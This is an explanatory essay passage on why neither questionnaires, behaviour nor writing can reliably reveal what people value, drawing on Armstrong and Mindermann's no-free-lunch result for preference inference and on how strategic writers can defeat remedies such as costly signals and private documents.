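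Some of the mismatches came from how participants answered the questionnaire. One participant realized that she had misread some of the questions, and another thought that Koreans like herself tend to pick answers in the middle. When participants compared the two profiles without knowing which was which, 5 of the 20 preferred the model's. People also answer questionnaires with a reader in mind, so even a perfect match would only show that a person had described herself the same way twice.

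### Why behaviour doesn't settle what a person wants

It would be natural to look at what people do instead. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot settle the matter either. They allow the observer more than any real observer could have, namely complete knowledge of what a person would do in every situation. Call this behaviour π. What the person wants is a *reward function* R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the way he gets from wants to actions is a *planner* p. An explanation of the behaviour is any pair for which

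p(R) = π.

For any R at all, some planner makes this true. One that always works is the planner that produces π whatever the person wants.

Suppose a man buys a lottery ticket every Friday. The table gives five explanations that all predict exactly the same purchases.

| What he wants | How he chooses | What a helpful machine would do |
|---|---|---|
| To be richer | He overestimates his chances | Talk him out of the ticket |
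| The excitement of the draw | Sensibly | Buy him the ticket |
| Nothing | He buys one on Fridays regardless | Nothing in particular |
| To do exactly what he does | Sensibly | Leave him to it |
| To be poorer | He does the reverse of what would serve his wants, with the same error about the odds | Take his money away |

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change what a sensible person would do. An observer can resolve some of the other ambiguities by watching the person in enough different situations. That doesn't help here, because the five explanations predict the same behavior in every situation and differ only in what would count as helping the person. Whatever a machine does, the person could have a set of wants for which the resulting loss is at least half the largest loss that any course of action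 could cause.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists do when many theories fit their data, doesn't show whether the man wants to be richer or poorer. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the pair. Every explanation must reproduce the man's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The third and fourth explanations contain little besides such a description, so they are close to the shortest possible. The fifth adds two minus signs to the first, reversing both the wants and the planner, which leaves the behaviour unchanged. It is therefore about as short as the first.

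They still have to show that the sensible explanation is longer than the empty ones, and for this they offer arguments but no proof. A full account of a person's errors would need a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and an explanation would have to include how strong this effect is and why it varies between products. People also disagree about what counts as an error, between cultures and sometimes from one day to the next, which suggests that the behaviour doesn't contain the answer. The result also depends on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible explanation is short. They reply that such a language would not be reasonable, though there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

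Armstrong and Mindermann themselves raise the objection that people judge one another's wants all the time and often agree. They answer that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong, and that nobody could have learned these from observation alone. One attempt to build in such assumptions, which they call promising, first treats a person as roughly rational apart from random mistakes, then adjusts the planner to fit systematic mistakes. Another idea is to treat human errors as sensible shortcuts for a brain with limited time. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it wrongly assumes people want what evolution "wanted".

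Both proposals supply an assumption of the kind the theorem requires, so neither refutes it. The theorem doesn't show that the necessary assumptions are many or controversial. Almost no one seriously doubts, for example, that lottery players would like to win. But the choice of assumption could decide the answer to a question on which reasonable people differ, such as whether the man enjoys the draw enough to justify the money.

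### Applying the argument to writing

Armstrong and Mindermann do not discuss texts, but their argument can be extended to them because writing is a kind of behaviour. The writer's values take the place of the reward function R, and the planner is whatever turns those values into words for a particular reader, including tact, fear and strategy. If we ask the writer what she values, her answer is more writing, which has to be explained in the same way.

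Consider two writers who may each publish something about a new policy. One is a frank supporter, who praises it with probability 0.9 whoever is reading. The other is a panderer, who doesn't care about the policy and says what her readers want to hear. Before the policy's friends she also praises it with probability 0.9, and before its opponents with probability 0.1. A reader who starts with even odds between the two multiplies them by the ratio of these probabilities:

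- Praise before friends: 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the odds stay even.
- Praise before opponents: 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so the odds become nine to one in favour of the frank supporter.

A reader would learn nothing about a writer's sincerity from a thousand articles written for the policy's supporters, but she would learn a good deal from one written for its opponents. A large corpus may therefore contain little evidence about who means what they write if it comes mostly from people addressing their own side.

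The second result seems to escape the theorem only because the reader has considered just two kinds of writer. A third might also not care about the policy but want a reputation for standing by her views, so she praises it with probability 0.9 to everyone. If all three are equally likely at first, then after one article praising the policy to friends and one praising it to opponents, the panderer's probability falls to 5% and the other two have 47% each. More articles of this kind won't separate those two. A fourth writer could hate the policy and always write the opposite of what she thinks, like the lottery player who wants to be poorer. Readers ignore this possibility because they know from outside the text that hardly anyone behaves that way.

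### Remedies, and writers who see them coming

Comparing what someone writes for *several audiences* works well when she expects each text to stay with the readers she wrote it for. A politician who promises opposite things in two towns relies on nobody reading both local papers. If a writer expects a journalist or a machine to collect everything she publishes, she is really writing for the collector, and her safest course is to write the same thing everywhere. The method also requires the reader to know who each text was for and what that audience wanted to hear. It tests only whether she supports the policy. To find out why, the reader would need to see how she reacts when the plan changes, as with the factory. Even then, a writer who knows which reason sounds best can keep giving it through several changes.

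*Costly statements* are harder to fake. Suppose praising the policy would lose a writer a contract worth $1,000. The frank supporter cares enough to accept the loss, while the panderer stays quiet because she would gain only $500 worth of goodwill. But readers who notice this will start to treat the lost contract as proof of conviction. If a reputation for integrity is worth $3,000 to the panderer, she will give up the contract too. A cost excludes only the writers who would lose more than they would gain by being believed, and the more readers trust the signal, the more writers can gain by sending it. Even an honest sacrifice mainly shows how much someone cares about the outcome. The homeowner might give more to the campaign against the factory than the resident who loves the meadow.

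A *statement against interest* can be evidence of a writer's values even if he didn't intend to sacrifice anything by making it. If a man writes that his town should reject a factory that would employ him, the prospect of that job can't be his motive. To rule out self-interest, though, the reader has to know all his interests. He may have just accepted a better job elsewhere. A writer can also make small statements against interest so that readers will believe him about something larger. A salesman who recommends the cheaper model may be earning the trust he needs to sell an expensive warranty.

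*Private documents* are most revealing when nobody expected outsiders to read them, as with the transcripts of the Federal Reserve's meetings before 1993. This remedy therefore works best for documents that already exist, and less well as people learn that researchers, courts or machines may read what they write. An executive who expects a lawsuit can write emails with the judge in mind. Ordinary people may likewise become more guarded with chatbots. After seeing what a model had extracted from their conversations, 17 of the 20 participants in Yun and colleagues' study worried about companies using the technology to build profiles of people's values.

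That leaves *assumptions about human psychology*, which the other remedies also need. A reader might assume that most people dislike lying, that few will keep up a pretence for years when it harms them, and that people generally want their families to be safe whether or not they mention it. The last assumption would have corrected the model's mistake about the man who never talked about national security. Such assumptions can be very effective. If only one consistent supporter in a hundred is a strategist imitating a sincere one, a reader who trusts them all will be right 99% of the time.

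That last figure comes entirely from the assumption about how common strategists are, because the texts are by design the same for both kinds of writer. How common strategists are depends on what they stand to gain. Suppose employers began to use software that screened applicants' writings for the right values. More applicants would learn what a sincere person's record looks like and produce one. If strategists came to make up a third of those with a consistent record, the odds that such a record was sincere would fall from 99 to 1 to only 2 to 1. The software would also reject some sincere applicants because their values, or their ways of expressing them, were unusual.
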